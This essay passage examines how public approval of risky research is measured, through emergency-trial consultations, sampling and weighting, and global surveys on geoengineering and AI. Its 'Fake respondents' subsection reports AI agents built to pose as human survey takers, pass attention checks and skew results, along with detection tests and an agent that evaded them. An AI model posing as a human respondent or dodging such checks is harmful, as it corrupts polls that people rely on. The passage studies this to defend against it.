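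The advice can still affect whether and how a trial goes ahead. The board must hear the results of the consultation before it votes. It may then require changes, ask for more consultation, or exclude a group whose members object, such as a religious sect, if there is a way to recognise them. If the community raises strenuous objections, the board may decide that the trial should not take place there. It may also approve the trial over the objections of part of the community, but FDA expects it to record its reasons. If nobody attends a consultation meeting, the board should not assume that nobody objects.

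FDA lets the board decide whether researchers must offer people a way to opt out beforehand, such as wearing a special bracelet. Someone who tells a surveyor they would refuse to take part may therefore still end up in the trial.

People outside the agency describe the arrangement more loosely. WCG, a commercial reviewer of trials, says the exception applies when the community knows about the research and agrees to it. The public is divided on whether consultation could replace consent. In a survey of 530 emergency department patients and visitors that Lecouturier and colleagues reviewed, 45 percent thought consultation and public notice were a reasonable substitute for a patient's consent. Only 5 percent knew of any current research in their community that used the exception.

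### Four questions and four levels of approval

Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, reviewed 15,958 pages of documents that researchers had sent to the FDA between 1996 and 2017. Researchers had submitted surveys for 27 of the 41 trials in the files, with answers from 42,448 people. They had reached about two-fifths of these people by dialling random telephone numbers. The rest were in convenience samples of people who were easy to reach, for instance at community meetings and fairs.

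Respondents answered four types of question: whether they would be willing to be in the trial, whether they would accept it for a family member, whether they would let researchers run it in their community, and whether they accepted in principle research without consent.

| Question | Yes, random samples | Yes, convenience samples | Yes, overall | No, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolling oneself | 70.0% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 15.7% |
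| Enrolling a family member | 73.3% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 21.4% |
| Running the trial in one's community | 80.6% | 89.9% | 86.5% | 7.7% |
| The principle | 68.2% | 53.8% | 58.4% | 24.8% |

People were much more willing to accept a trial in their community than the principle that would allow it. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 28 percent would have accepted the trial without endorsing the principle. But not every survey included every question, so some of the gap may come from differences between the respondents. The gap was 12 percentage points in the random samples and 36 in the convenience samples.

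Sampling error probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since Lecouturier and colleagues found something similar in earlier, smaller surveys. In most of those, about half the respondents rejected research without consent in general, but more than half said they would take part themselves. One suggested explanation is that people are reluctant to deprive others of a promising treatment. Feldman and colleagues point out that this cannot explain why the community question drew so much more support than the principle, because both involve deciding for other people.

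A respondent could consistently believe that doctors should not generally experiment on people without asking, and that a particular trial, with a clear purpose and several safeguards, is a fair exception. Nobody should count that person's yes to one trial as support for a general exception to consent.

This makes any claim that the public consented hard to assess. As with the British survey on animal experiments, each side could cite a different figure, either that nearly nine in ten people approved or that fewer than six in ten did. The question about enrolling oneself is the closest to the decision a patient makes on a consent form. On that question, 27 percent did not say yes. That includes 11 percent who were neutral, unsure or gave no answer, and a doctor could not enrol a conscious patient who answered "not sure".

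Even that question had no standard wording. Some surveys asked whether people would "want" to be in the study, while others asked whether they would be "willing", would "accept" it or would "be okay with" it. Sites in the same trial often used different versions. Someone who would be okay with being in a trial does not necessarily want to be in it, so the 73 percent combines different degrees of support.

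Approval also depends on what the trial involves. In another survey that Lecouturier and colleagues reviewed, 73 percent of 204 emergency patients would have taken part without consent in a study that added minimal risk, but only 50 percent in one that added more. In a different survey, 83 percent of emergency patients approved of a doctor giving them an experimental drug outside any study, but only 70 percent approved of receiving it in a randomised trial. Among patients at a geriatric clinic, the figures were 67 and 48 percent. The trial would have protected them more, since scientists and an ethics board would have reviewed it first. Perhaps these patients distrusted research, or disliked leaving their treatment to chance.

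### Who answered and who ended up in the trials

The convenience samples were more favourable than the random samples about enrolling oneself and running the trial locally, but less favourable about enrolling a family member and about the principle. When Feldman and colleagues accounted for race and sex, using the surveys that had reported both, the convenience samples were also more favourable about enrolling a family member, which left the principle as the only question on which they approved less.

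It is hard to know why, because the comparison mixes the effect of how researchers found people with the effect of what they told them. Some people in the convenience samples had sat through a long presentation and others had heard a few sentences at a fair, while the telephone surveys used scripts.

Neither method reached a group that resembled the patients. African Americans made up 16.7 percent of US respondents but 29.3 percent of the people enrolled at US sites, among those whose race was recorded. Men made up 42.9 percent of respondents but 65.6 percent of those enrolled. Many researchers deliberately approached African American groups, but this helped only slightly. The African American share was 13.7 percent in the random samples and 17.5 percent in the convenience samples.

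This matters because groups with more African Americans or more men tended to approve less. Few trials had reported answers by race or sex, so Feldman and colleagues compared whole groups of respondents. For every additional 10 percentage points of African Americans in a group, the odds of approving the principle were about 30 percent lower, which would reduce approval from the overall 58.4 percent to about 50 percent. The surveys' shortfall of African Americans was nearly 13 points. Groups with a larger share of men approved less on the three other questions, but showed no clear difference on the principle.

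These patterns are across groups, so they do not prove that individual African Americans or men were less favourable. Groups with more men might also have differed in age or income, which the study could not take into account. Still, the surveys under-represented the people most likely to be enrolled, and the evidence suggests that this made approval look higher than it was. Researchers could have corrected for some of this by giving some answers more weight, but they did not weight any survey by race, and where they weighted by sex, they matched the general population instead of the likely patients.

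### How much approval is enough

The FDA has never set a minimum level of public approval for a trial or explained how much a survey should count in a board's decision. Two boards could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same 60 percent approval while both following the rule.

Some institutions have filled the gap themselves. At the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio, the board first reviews the science and the consent procedures and may give "approval in principle". According to the center's *Guidance on Planned Emergency Research, Exception from Informed Consent* (2016), this means the trial will probably go ahead if consultation shows "a positive consensus in the community". A later passage requires only that "the preponderance of the feedback" be positive. A preponderance could be 55 percent, which few people would call a consensus, and the guide gives no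 number for either.

It does suggest consulting at least 100 potential patients and holding about ten meetings, though the board may ask for more. Even a simple random sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so 55 approvals could not establish that a majority was in favour. People who come to meetings are not a random sample, because they choose whether to attend.

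The Texas guide sets a higher bar for the public's answers than FDA does, which brings it closer to treating consultation as permission. This gives residents more influence, but it also gives researchers a stronger reason to consult audiences likely to approve.

### A trial that changed, up to a point

The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota consulted the public before a trial that compared two ways of sedating critically ill patients. *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research* (Smischney, Pannu and colleagues, 2018) describes four focus groups with 27 members in total. Three groups met at the clinic. The fourth met at a separate medical centre whose patients usually had no connection with Mayo, and its members were more sceptical of research. All four groups supported the trial.

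Members wanted the researchers to tell patients or their families about the trial as soon as was appropriate, and this influenced when and how staff would tell them. Without prompting, they also asked that people be able to have their data removed afterwards, which they saw as equivalent to giving informed consent. The clinic's review board had similar worries about patients' autonomy and also wanted a right of withdrawal.

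Federal rules conflicted with a right to withdraw data already collected, and such a right could also bias the results. If families of patients who died were more likely to withdraw the data, the treatment would look safer than it was, and later patients could be harmed. The public's concern was still a real one, and after several meetings with the regulators, the researchers settled on a compromise. People who withdrew could keep data from later procedures out of the study, but everything collected before staff spoke to them would stay in.

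The focus groups had only 27 members, but they had raised a request that a survey asking only for approval would probably have missed. Open meetings did worse, and nobody came to the first one, although 49 percent of the 530 people in the emergency department survey had said they would attend a community meeting.

It is harder to find cases in which a board refused a trial because of the public's answers, and the reporting rules make such cases hard to count. FDA asks researchers to file evidence of public disclosure, but filing the results of consultation is optional. Feldman and colleagues wanted FDA to require a record of how researchers changed their plans in response to the public. Without such a record, outsiders cannot tell how often consultation affects a trial.

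### The PolyHeme dispute

The best-known controversy over the exception concerned PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from human haemoglobin. It could carry oxygen and suited every blood type. Northfield wanted to test it on people in haemorrhagic shock, a life-threatening condition caused by severe blood loss. For these patients, ambulances carried salt water, which replaces lost fluid but cannot carry oxygen.

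The trial had two phases. In the ambulance, patients received either PolyHeme or salt water, assigned at random. At the hospital, staff sought consent to continue, but if they could not get it and nobody withdrew the patient, the patient stayed in the trial. Patients in the PolyHeme group then received up to six units of it instead of blood over a period of up to twelve hours, while the others received blood as needed.

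In a letter to FDA, Grassley (2006), then chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, noted that review boards in 18 states had approved the trial and that an unknown number had refused it. He attached an open letter by three ethicists, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, who supported the exception and accepted its use in the ambulance. They objected to its use in the hospital phase because the exception applies only where available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and hospitals had blood. Donated blood has its own risks, and the three agreed that comparing it with PolyHeme was worthwhile, but only in patients who had consented. Northfield's chief executive disagreed.

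The company did survey the public. Feldman and colleagues found surveys of 500 randomly chosen people and 2,493 others in the PolyHeme files. At least one version asked whether respondents would "want to be enrolled into this type of study". That question covered both phases of the trial together, so a yes does not show whether people would have agreed to go without blood once they reached a hospital that had it. No level of approval could have answered the ethicists' objection that the trial did not meet the legal conditions for asking the community instead of the patient. Some boards refused the trial for the same reason.

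Other boards should have learned of those refusals. The rule requires a board that turns down such a trial to send its reasons to the sponsor, who must pass them on to FDA and to other boards considering the same study. The three ethicists could not confirm that this had happened.

Norman Fost, a bioethicist who defended the PolyHeme trial, argued in *Blood substitute study raises consent questions* that the purpose of consent is to keep people out of research they would refuse if they understood it, and that this does not always require asking each patient first. He pointed to the duty to publicise trials and seek public input, and added that many communities would welcome access to an experimental treatment. But a survey can only estimate how many people would refuse and can't identify them. Only an opt-out can protect those individuals, and it works only for people who know about it and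 take the trouble to use it. According to Lepley of Virginia Commonwealth University, about 50 people in the Richmond area of Virginia obtained bracelets to stay out of the trial. Around a million people lived there, and if the 15.7 percent who refused personal enrolment across all the surveys were typical, more than 150,000 of them would have said no. Most of those people had presumably never heard of the trial, or thought their chance of being in it too small to justify a bracelet.

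Bioethics Today's *A Bloody Mess* attributed the public outcry to the community having been "caught off guard" despite the required consultation. Proto (2006) suggested that the controversy was also adding to resistance to a trial of a rival blood substitute, Hemopure, although safety concerns had already stalled that trial.

Northfield's trial enrolled 714 patients, 79 percent of them men. *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock* (2009) reported no significant difference in deaths at 30 days but more adverse events with PolyHeme. Investigators recorded heart attacks in 3 percent of the PolyHeme group and 1 percent of the other patients, though a panel that did not know which treatment each patient had received found no discernible difference. The paper judged PolyHeme's balance of benefit and risk favourable where blood is needed but unavailable, which is the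 situation in an ambulance but not in the hospital phase that caused the dispute.

### Asking in the waiting room

A recent trial at six American hospitals shows what consultation costs and how its results can mislead. The Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice for Intubation (RSI) enrolled 2,365 people to compare ketamine with etomidate, two drugs doctors use to sedate patients before inserting a breathing tube. Both drugs were already in common use, so the trial added little or no risk for patients.

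In *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice*, Lewis, Israel and colleagues (2026) report that staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in the waiting rooms of emergency departments and intensive care units. Another 156 people came to town halls, and 82 joined small discussion groups. To meet the separate duty of public disclosure, the hospitals bought social media advertisements, which people viewed about 1.2 million times. At the five sites that counted clicks, fewer than 2 percent of viewers followed the link.

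Consultation and disclosure together took an average of 139 hours of staff and investigator time per site and cost about $18,822, of which about $13,847 went to consultation. These figures rely on recalled working hours and exclude the coordinating centre's considerable work. Some earlier trials had spent $50,000 to $60,000 per site. The waiting-room surveys were cheap, at roughly $20 per completed interview using the report's hourly rates, so expense is a poor reason not to run them.

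About 96 percent of those surveyed agreed that the trial was important, and 92 percent "agreed with or were indifferent to" running it without consent. The second figure combines two groups, so the share who actually agreed could be 90 percent or 50 percent. Lewis and colleagues left the breakdown for a later report. Indifferent respondents may have thought about the matter and had no objection, but they may also not have followed the question or have wanted to get back to a sick relative. The people asking also worked on the trial, which may have made it awkward to object.

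Feldman and colleagues counted neutral answers separately, so their figures show how much merging them with yes answers can raise approval. If they had counted people who were neutral, were unsure or gave no answer as saying yes, approval of the principle would have risen from 58 to 75 percent, and approval of a trial in one's community from 86.5 to 92 percent, the same figure as in the RSI trial. The RSI result is therefore not evidence of unusually strong support, even though the trial carried so little risk.

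If the patients had held the same views as the people in the waiting rooms, about 8 percent of them, or roughly 190 of the 2,365, would have objected to a trial without consent. The hospitals offered opt-out bracelets. They also used the public's comments to revise documents and train staff, but did not track which changes came from the public.

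## Choosing whose opinion counts and reaching them

Researchers who ran emergency trials knew roughly which patients they would enrol, but the people they surveyed did not resemble those patients. Finding a representative sample is harder for a virus laboratory or a climate experiment, because people disagree about who is affected and organisers must first choose which population to sample.

### Voters, neighbours or everyone

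A pollster could ask voters in the country hosting the project, residents near the site, the people most exposed to the harm wherever they live, or everyone on Earth. The best choice depends mainly on how far the harm could spread.

Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so a leak from a laboratory that studies it would mainly endanger people nearby. It makes sense to ask them first. Voters elsewhere also have some claim to be heard, since they pay for the laboratory and may benefit from its vaccines, and if every town can refuse, there may be nowhere to put it. But in a national poll, people who risk nothing would easily outnumber those who live nearby. Even for a local poll, the electoral roll is a poor list to sample from, because it omits children and many foreign residents, who face the same risk.

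If a cooling project weakened a monsoon, it would affect farmers in several countries who depend on that rain and might be a minority in each, so the natural population to poll is the people most exposed. But someone has to decide who those people are, and climate models often disagree about rainfall. An organiser who expected a refusal could choose a model that put the objectors outside the polling area, so it would be wise to publish the area's boundary and the reasons for it before any interviews.

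The case for polling everyone in the world is strongest for research on superintelligence, particles in the stratosphere, and viruses that spread between people. Even for this research, a national poll is more likely to have an effect, because a national government can stop the project and has to answer to its own voters. But a national poll still leaves out people in other countries.

A world poll must also give equal weight either to people or to countries. If pollsters interview 1,000 people in each country and average the results, one Estonian counts for about as much as 1,000 Indians. If they weight everyone equally, small nations barely affect the result, and neither do small peoples within nations. CFG's *What Europeans think about solar radiation modification*, a policy brief on solar geoengineering, notes that the Sámi people in Sweden have clearly opposed testing it. The Sámi probably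 number between 20,000 and 40,000 in a country of more than 10 million, so a random sample of 1,000 Swedes would include about two to four of them. To learn what such a group thinks, pollsters have to deliberately interview extra members of it.

### What 1,000 answers can show

For a simple random sample, the likely error, or margin of error, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence: if the pollster repeated the survey many times, the true figure would lie within the margin in about 95 cases out of 100. With 1,000 respondents and p at 50 percent, where the margin is widest, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or 3.1 percentage points either way. The size of the population hardly matters. A truly random sample of 1,000 would measure the opinion of the world about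 as precisely as that of a city.

No real sample exactly matches its population, so pollsters use weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. If people under 30 make up 20 percent of the population but only 10 percent of the sample, each of them counts double. This corrects the balance of ages but makes the result less stable, because it depends more on a few people. Weighting multiplies the variance by a factor called the design effect, and the margin of error grows with the square root of that factor. With a design effect of 1.5, the margin for 1,000 people rises from 3.1 points to 3.1 × √1.5, or 3.8 points, the same as for an unweighted sample of 667.

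The margin of error covers only chance differences in who is selected. It doesn't cover the error caused by people who never answer, and they are usually the great majority. Response rates to the Pew Research Center's telephone polls in the United States fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018. The error from nonresponse equals the share of people who do not respond, multiplied by the difference between their opinions and those of the people who do. Suppose 40 percent of those invited respond and 70 percent of them approve of an experiment, while only 55 percent of the others would have approved. True approval is then 61 percent, and the poll is wrong by nine points, however many people it includes. Weighting helps if the missing people are mostly young or poor, because a census shows how many such people the sample should include. It helps much less if they are missing because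 they distrust scientists, since censuses don't measure distrust.

Most international surveys on risky technology use online panels rather than random samples. Panel members have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for money, and the survey company invites them until it has filled its quotas, such as a set number of women over 55 from each region. When researchers call such a sample "nationally representative", they generally mean that it matches the country on the traits in the quotas. Pollsters often quote a margin of error for these samples, although the formula strictly applies only to random ones. A few companies recruit their panels by writing to random addresses and lend a device to anyone without internet access, which is better but costs more.

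### Counting by votes or by exposure

Weighting can also change whose opinion a poll represents. In this invented example, Group A lives near a proposed laboratory and Group B lives farther away.

| | Share of voters | Share of those exposed | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Group B | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Everyone, counted by voters | | | 68% |
| Everyone, counted by exposure | | | 54% |

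If each group is weighted by its share of voters, approval is 0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 75, or 68 percent. If the same opinions are weighted by each group's share of the people exposed, approval is 0.60 × 40 + 0.40 × 75, or 54 percent, assuming that the exposed members of each group think like the rest of it. Approval would drop below half if Group A made up more than about 71 percent of those exposed.

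The second figure is also less certain. A random sample of 1,000 voters would include about 200 people from Group A, and to represent exposure the pollster would have to count each of them three times and each person from Group B half. The margin of error would be a little over four points, not quite small enough to establish that a majority of the exposed approve. If the pollster instead planned to interview 600 people from Group A and 400 from Group B, the margin on the same question would be about three points, and weighting could still recover the voters' figure with a margin of about 3.5 points. Pollsters therefore have a good reason to choose the population before collecting any answers.

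Exposure weights are only as accurate as the risk estimates behind them. Engineers can at least map who lives downwind of a factory or laboratory, but nobody has a comparable map for advanced AI. If the feared harm is extinction, everyone is equally exposed and the weights make no difference. Weighting by exposure also hides that 60 percent of Group A did not approve. Reporting each group's result separately would show this, and organisers could also require a majority in each group.

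### Thirty countries on cooling the planet

One of the largest surveys on technologies for altering the climate ran from August to December 2022. For *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies*, Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries and 19 languages, with at least 1,000 in each country. They used the online panel company Norstat and set quotas for age, gender and region, with broader quotas for education and income. They classed 19 countries as Global North and 11 as Global South, following a United Nations list that puts Singapore and Saudi Arabia in the South.

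Each person read about one of three groups of technologies: solar geoengineering, carbon removal that relies on ecosystems such as forests, or engineered carbon removal such as machines that filter the air. The figures on solar geoengineering come from about a third of the sample, or about 330 people per country. Even with random selection, the margin of error for a single country would have been more than five percentage points, so the comparison between North and South is more reliable than any national result.

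People in the South were more favourable to every technology except planting forests, which both groups liked equally. When asked which policies on a list they would support before anyone used solar geoengineering, 61 percent of southerners and 45 percent of northerners chose national funding for research and development. Irvine (2024), in *Landmark study shows the Global South is more supportive of SRM geoengineering*, points out that even northern support for stratospheric particles averaged 3.11 on a five-point scale, just above neutral. Northerners worried more about side effects and threats to people and nature, while southerners worried more about an unfair split of the risks between rich and poor countries and about governments losing the motivation to cut emissions.

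Because of these differences, total support depends on whether each country or each person counts equally. If each of the 30 countries counts equally, support for funding solar geoengineering research is just over 50 percent, which is nearly a tie. But nearly four-fifths of the people in those countries live in the 11 southern ones. Weighting by population raises support to about 57 percent, a fairly clear majority, assuming that the group averages hold in the biggest countries.

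Southern respondents to the survey by Baum and colleagues were younger than northern ones, with an average age of 37 against 45, and 53 percent had lived through a major natural disaster in the previous three years, compared with 33 percent in the North. Once the analysis included each country's average age, the gap in support between North and South was no longer statistically significant. Younger populations may be more open to these technologies, but the result could also partly reflect who is online. The survey fell short of its quotas for people aged 65 to 74 in India, Indonesia, Chile, Saudi Arabia and the Dominican Republic, and it excluded everyone over 74. If older people in those countries are more cautious and harder to reach online, the sample would overstate southern support. Baum and colleagues also warn that the answers may be "pseudo-opinions", since hardly anyone had heard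 of the technologies.

Even so, it is much better evidence than what came before. Three countries, the United States, Britain and Germany, had accounted for more than 60 percent of all country appearances in this research. Another 20-country study, *Public opinion about solar radiation management* (2024), included only five countries from the Global South and surveyed 4,583 students and 2,248 members of the general public. The general public sample averaged about 112 people per country, which gives a margin of error of nine percentage points at best.

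### Newer surveys and the people they miss

International surveys on AI also have to decide whom to count. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary rules for AI. In every country except China, where the result was too uncertain to call, they preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. They were more divided about who should make the rules. People in five countries favoured international over national regulation, but the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. A poll of only China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI, would therefore have missed the preference for international regulation in the other five.

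In the same survey, respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. A sample with too many such people would make the public look more willing to take risks with AI than it is. Lundgren and Tallberg set quotas for education, which reduces this problem, but many surveys do not.

Other recent work reaches a narrower range of people. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on military AI, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026. Seven were in Europe or North America and the others were China and Taiwan, so the study is, in its own words, "not a map of global public opinion". A poll by the research firm Public First, which GZERO Media (2026) covered in June, included a wider range of countries. It surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia,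 Nigeria and Vietnam. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared the public with AI practitioners, but most of its respondents were Europeans in their late twenties to mid-forties. The survey was only in English and missed the elderly, the young and rural people with little access to technology. Thirty percent of its public respondents worked in technology, though their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest.

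Online surveys cannot reach people who are offline. *Measuring digital development* (2025), a report from the UN telecommunications agency, ITU, puts their number at 2.2 billion, most of them in low- and middle-income countries. That is about 27 percent of humanity. If a flawless online poll of everyone else found 70 percent approval of a project, approval among the whole population could be anywhere from 51 percent, if everyone offline disapproved, to 78 percent, if they all approved. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but the poll cannot narrow the range. Poor farmers without internet access may also be among the people a change in rainfall would hurt most. If so, giving more weight to the opinions of those most exposed would widen the range.

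In climate research, the people most at risk have often been the least likely to be surveyed. *How publics in small-island states view climate change* (Mildenberger, Constantino and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of more than 100 international surveys, with 3.5 million respondents, that had never included 30 countries. Nearly all of these were small island states in the Pacific and Indian Oceans, some of which may become uninhabitable. The researchers tried to fill the gap in mid-2022 by recruiting 14,710 people in 55 island states and territories through Facebook advertisements. They used quotas to keep the sample varied and weighted it by age and gender.

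In each place, between 89 and 100 percent of respondents accepted that humans are changing the climate, compared with 56 percent of Americans. American polls would therefore have been a poor guide to island opinion. But some of the difference may be due to the method, because the islanders were Facebook users who had chosen to click on an advertisement, and people worried about the climate may have been more likely to click.

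Face-to-face interviews can reach people whom online surveys cannot. The research network Afrobarometer regularly interviews random samples of people in person in more than 30 African countries, including in remote villages. This takes more time and money than an online panel, but the difference is small for a project that could alter a continent's weather.

### Fake respondents

A newer problem for online polls is that some respondents may not be people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, used an ordinary commercial model and a prompt of about 500 words to build an AI agent that fills in questionnaires by itself. Each time, Westwood gave the agent a new identity, including age, income, education and home state, and its answers were consistent with that identity. It moved the mouse and typed at a human pace, with occasional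 spelling mistakes.

Pollsters have long relied on attention checks, such as an instruction to tick "disagree" on a certain line. As *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains, these checks were meant to catch careless humans. Westwood's AI agent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 of them. When a question asked it to write computer code or recite the Constitution, it always declined, as most people would. A short instruction added to its prompt made it favour one political party while still reporting its assigned party affiliation.

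Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls taken in the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents on average and were very close. A consent poll might be more robust if real approval is further from the required threshold. If 48 percent of 1,000 real people approve and the project needs a majority, 41 fake yes answers would be enough. If 54 percent approve and the project needs 60 percent, it would take 150. But the incentive to fake answers may be greater than in an election poll, because a favourable result could let a valuable project start.

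Westwood's results show what an agent can do once it is in a survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in an unpublished paper, *Reply to Westwood*, that getting in is the hard part. The better panels track each member's identity, device and past behaviour, so a fake respondent would need a credible history as well as credible answers. They also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code, which prevents others from checking the results. One of them works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in reassuring customers, but their objection about access is sound. Westwood also accepted that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be selected for the survey.

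Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught agents without wrongly flagging many humans. One checked for typing that was too fast, too even or pasted in an unusual way. Another used tasks that are easy for an AI and almost impossible for a person. Two hid instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people don't see. The last was reCAPTCHA, Google's tool for detecting automated visitors.

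Only 2.4 percent of the people tested in person failed any of the five checks. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent at Prolific to 41 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with the other five between 9 and 20 percent. Some of those who failed were probably humans who pasted text or looked things up, and the samples were small, with 76 to 205 people per platform. Still, the differences are large enough that whoever runs a consent poll should not choose a supplier on price alone. Mechanical Turk respondents also rated using AI to complete surveys as far more ethical than the people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant once Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed.

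An expert who knew all the tests in advance did build an agent that went undetected, although it did not have to pass reCAPTCHA. Zhang and colleagues found this reassuring because the agent cost $6.23 per survey to run and the survey paid $1. That loss would deter someone who fills in questionnaires for a living, but not a company or a foreign government that wanted a particular answer. Completing 41 surveys would cost them about $255, though they would also have to obtain the accounts. Pollsters can make such manipulation harder by keeping their tests secret and changing them often.

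Humans still cause much of the bad data in online surveys. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a global trade in survey fraud, in which people buy and sell worker accounts on Facebook and pose as residents of countries they have never lived in. Genuine respondents also get help from chatbots. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted on a page that asked for an answer in their own words. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends giving participants explicit instructions about AI use, asking them directly whether they used it, and tracking their keystrokes.

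The most reliable defence against fake respondents is to choose who is polled instead of letting people sign up. Westwood thinks polls that draw telephone numbers or home addresses at random are probably immune, since fake respondents can't volunteer for them. This is a second reason, besides the statistical one, to use random samples in a poll that could authorise dangerous research.

Some researchers deliberately use AI in place of respondents. In "silicon sampling", they ask a language model to answer as various imaginary people would, which is tempting where real people are expensive to reach. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared such answers with the European Social Survey and concluded that the models reproduce assumptions about countries rather than the attitudes of individuals. Earlier work that it reviews found that simulated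 people disagree with one another far less than real people do, and that models' default answers most resemble those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The method is therefore likely to be least accurate for the populations that pollsters most need help with. Even if the answers were accurate, simulated people bear none of the research's risks and cannot give permission for it.

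### Children and people not yet born

Nearly every survey in this section was limited to adults. In a rich country with few children, this leaves out about a fifth of the population, but roughly half of all Nigerians are under 18. Teenagers can answer a questionnaire if their parents agree, and organisers of a project whose effects will last for decades have little excuse for leaving them out. Somebody else has to answer for small children. Parents are the obvious choice, but their own interests may influence their answers. A pollster could ask half the parents to answer for themselves and the other half to answer for their child, which would at least show whether the two groups' answers differ.

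Weighting cannot represent people who do not exist yet, because it multiplies answers and they have given none. Their numbers also make it hard to count people by exposure. About 130 million babies are born each year, so in about 63 years as many people will have been born as are alive today. If an irreversible project exposed present and future people equally, those who cannot be polled would outnumber those who can.

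Organisers can ask people to speak as members of later generations. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba had some residents discuss its future as if they were living in 2060, and these groups tended to propose more ambitious long-term plans than groups who spoke as themselves. CFG describes a British public dialogue on solar geoengineering in which the 52 participants drew up principles for research, including one to give priority to future generations. Another approach is to appoint somebody to speak for future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, whose recommendations public bodies need a good reason to refuse.

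## Informing people before asking them

A representative sample can still consist mostly of people who have never heard of the research. *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research* (MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 552 adults in Australia and the United States about dual-use research, which aims to help people but could harm them through an accident or deliberate misuse. Only 23 percent had heard of it, yet 64 percent gave a definite answer on whether it was acceptable, so at least two-fifths of the sample were judging something they had just learned about.

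### Opinions made up on the spot

Many of those answers were probably non-attitudes, answers that people make up on the spot when asked about something they had no opinion on. The political scientist Philip Converse made the problem famous in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a study in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, only about 65 percent of people took the same side from one interview to the next, when 50 percent would have done so by chance. If everyone either had a fixed opinion or picked a side at random, only about 30 percent had an opinion.

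People's answers had drifted no further apart after four years than after two, which is not what we would expect if they had simply changed their minds. Christopher Achen later objected that vague questions could also make people with real opinions give unstable answers. A lack of real opinions and vague questions may both be part of the explanation. Either way, a single answer is a poor guide to what the same person would say next time.

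In the late 1970s George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law the researchers had invented, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion. When the Washington Post asked Americans in 1995 whether the imaginary law should be repealed, 24 percent said yes and 19 percent said no. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about real but obscure bills and found that such answers are not entirely random, because people guess what a bill would do from its name and base their opinion on that guess.

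Guesses do more damage in a consent poll than in an ordinary one. An ordinary poll describes opinion, and a later poll can correct its errors, but a consent poll would turn guesses into permission to expose people to a risk, perhaps an irreversible one. Suppose 30 percent of respondents have a real opinion of a project, and only 40 percent of those approve. If the rest answer at random, total approval is 0.30 × 40 + 0.70 × 50, or 47 percent. If they lean towards agreeing, and 60 percent of them say yes, total approval is 54 percent, a majority, even though most people with an opinion were against the project.

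Pollsters can remove many of the guesses by offering "don't know" as an answer. But if the experiment is obscure, that may leave hardly any opinions to count, so organisers who want a usable result have to explain the research first.

### Three ways to inform people

The cheapest way to inform people is to include a short briefing in the survey. Organisers can also hold a deliberative poll or put the question to a citizens' jury, a small panel that hears witnesses for several days. Pamuk's proposed science court would be such a jury, with scientists arguing on each side.

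| | Short briefing | Deliberative poll | Citizens' jury or science court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | 1,000 or more | 200 to 500 | 12 to 25 |
| Time for learning | Minutes | A weekend, or several online sessions | Several days |
| Rough cost | Tens of thousands of dollars | Hundreds of thousands or more, if in person | Tens of thousands or more |
| Margin of error, if chance selects the members | 3 points or less | 4 to 7 points | 20 points or more |
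| Main risk of bias | One text supplies nearly everything people know | People who give up a weekend may differ from those who refuse | A few forceful members, or the better advocate, can decide the outcome |

These costs are order-of-magnitude estimates. If organisers of an in-person deliberative poll paid 500 people $300 each and spent $700 per person on travel and lodging, they would spend $500,000, not including the cost of moderators.

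In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin argues against giving questions about public values to a jury, even one of 25 people. With so few members, nobody can tell whether they resemble the public at the start or whether later changes in their opinions are more than chance. Juries also try to agree, which puts pressure on dissenters. Fishkin's earlier article, *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical*, cites work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein showing that jury-like groups tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. A panel that began slightly in favour of a virus experiment might end up strongly in favour for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

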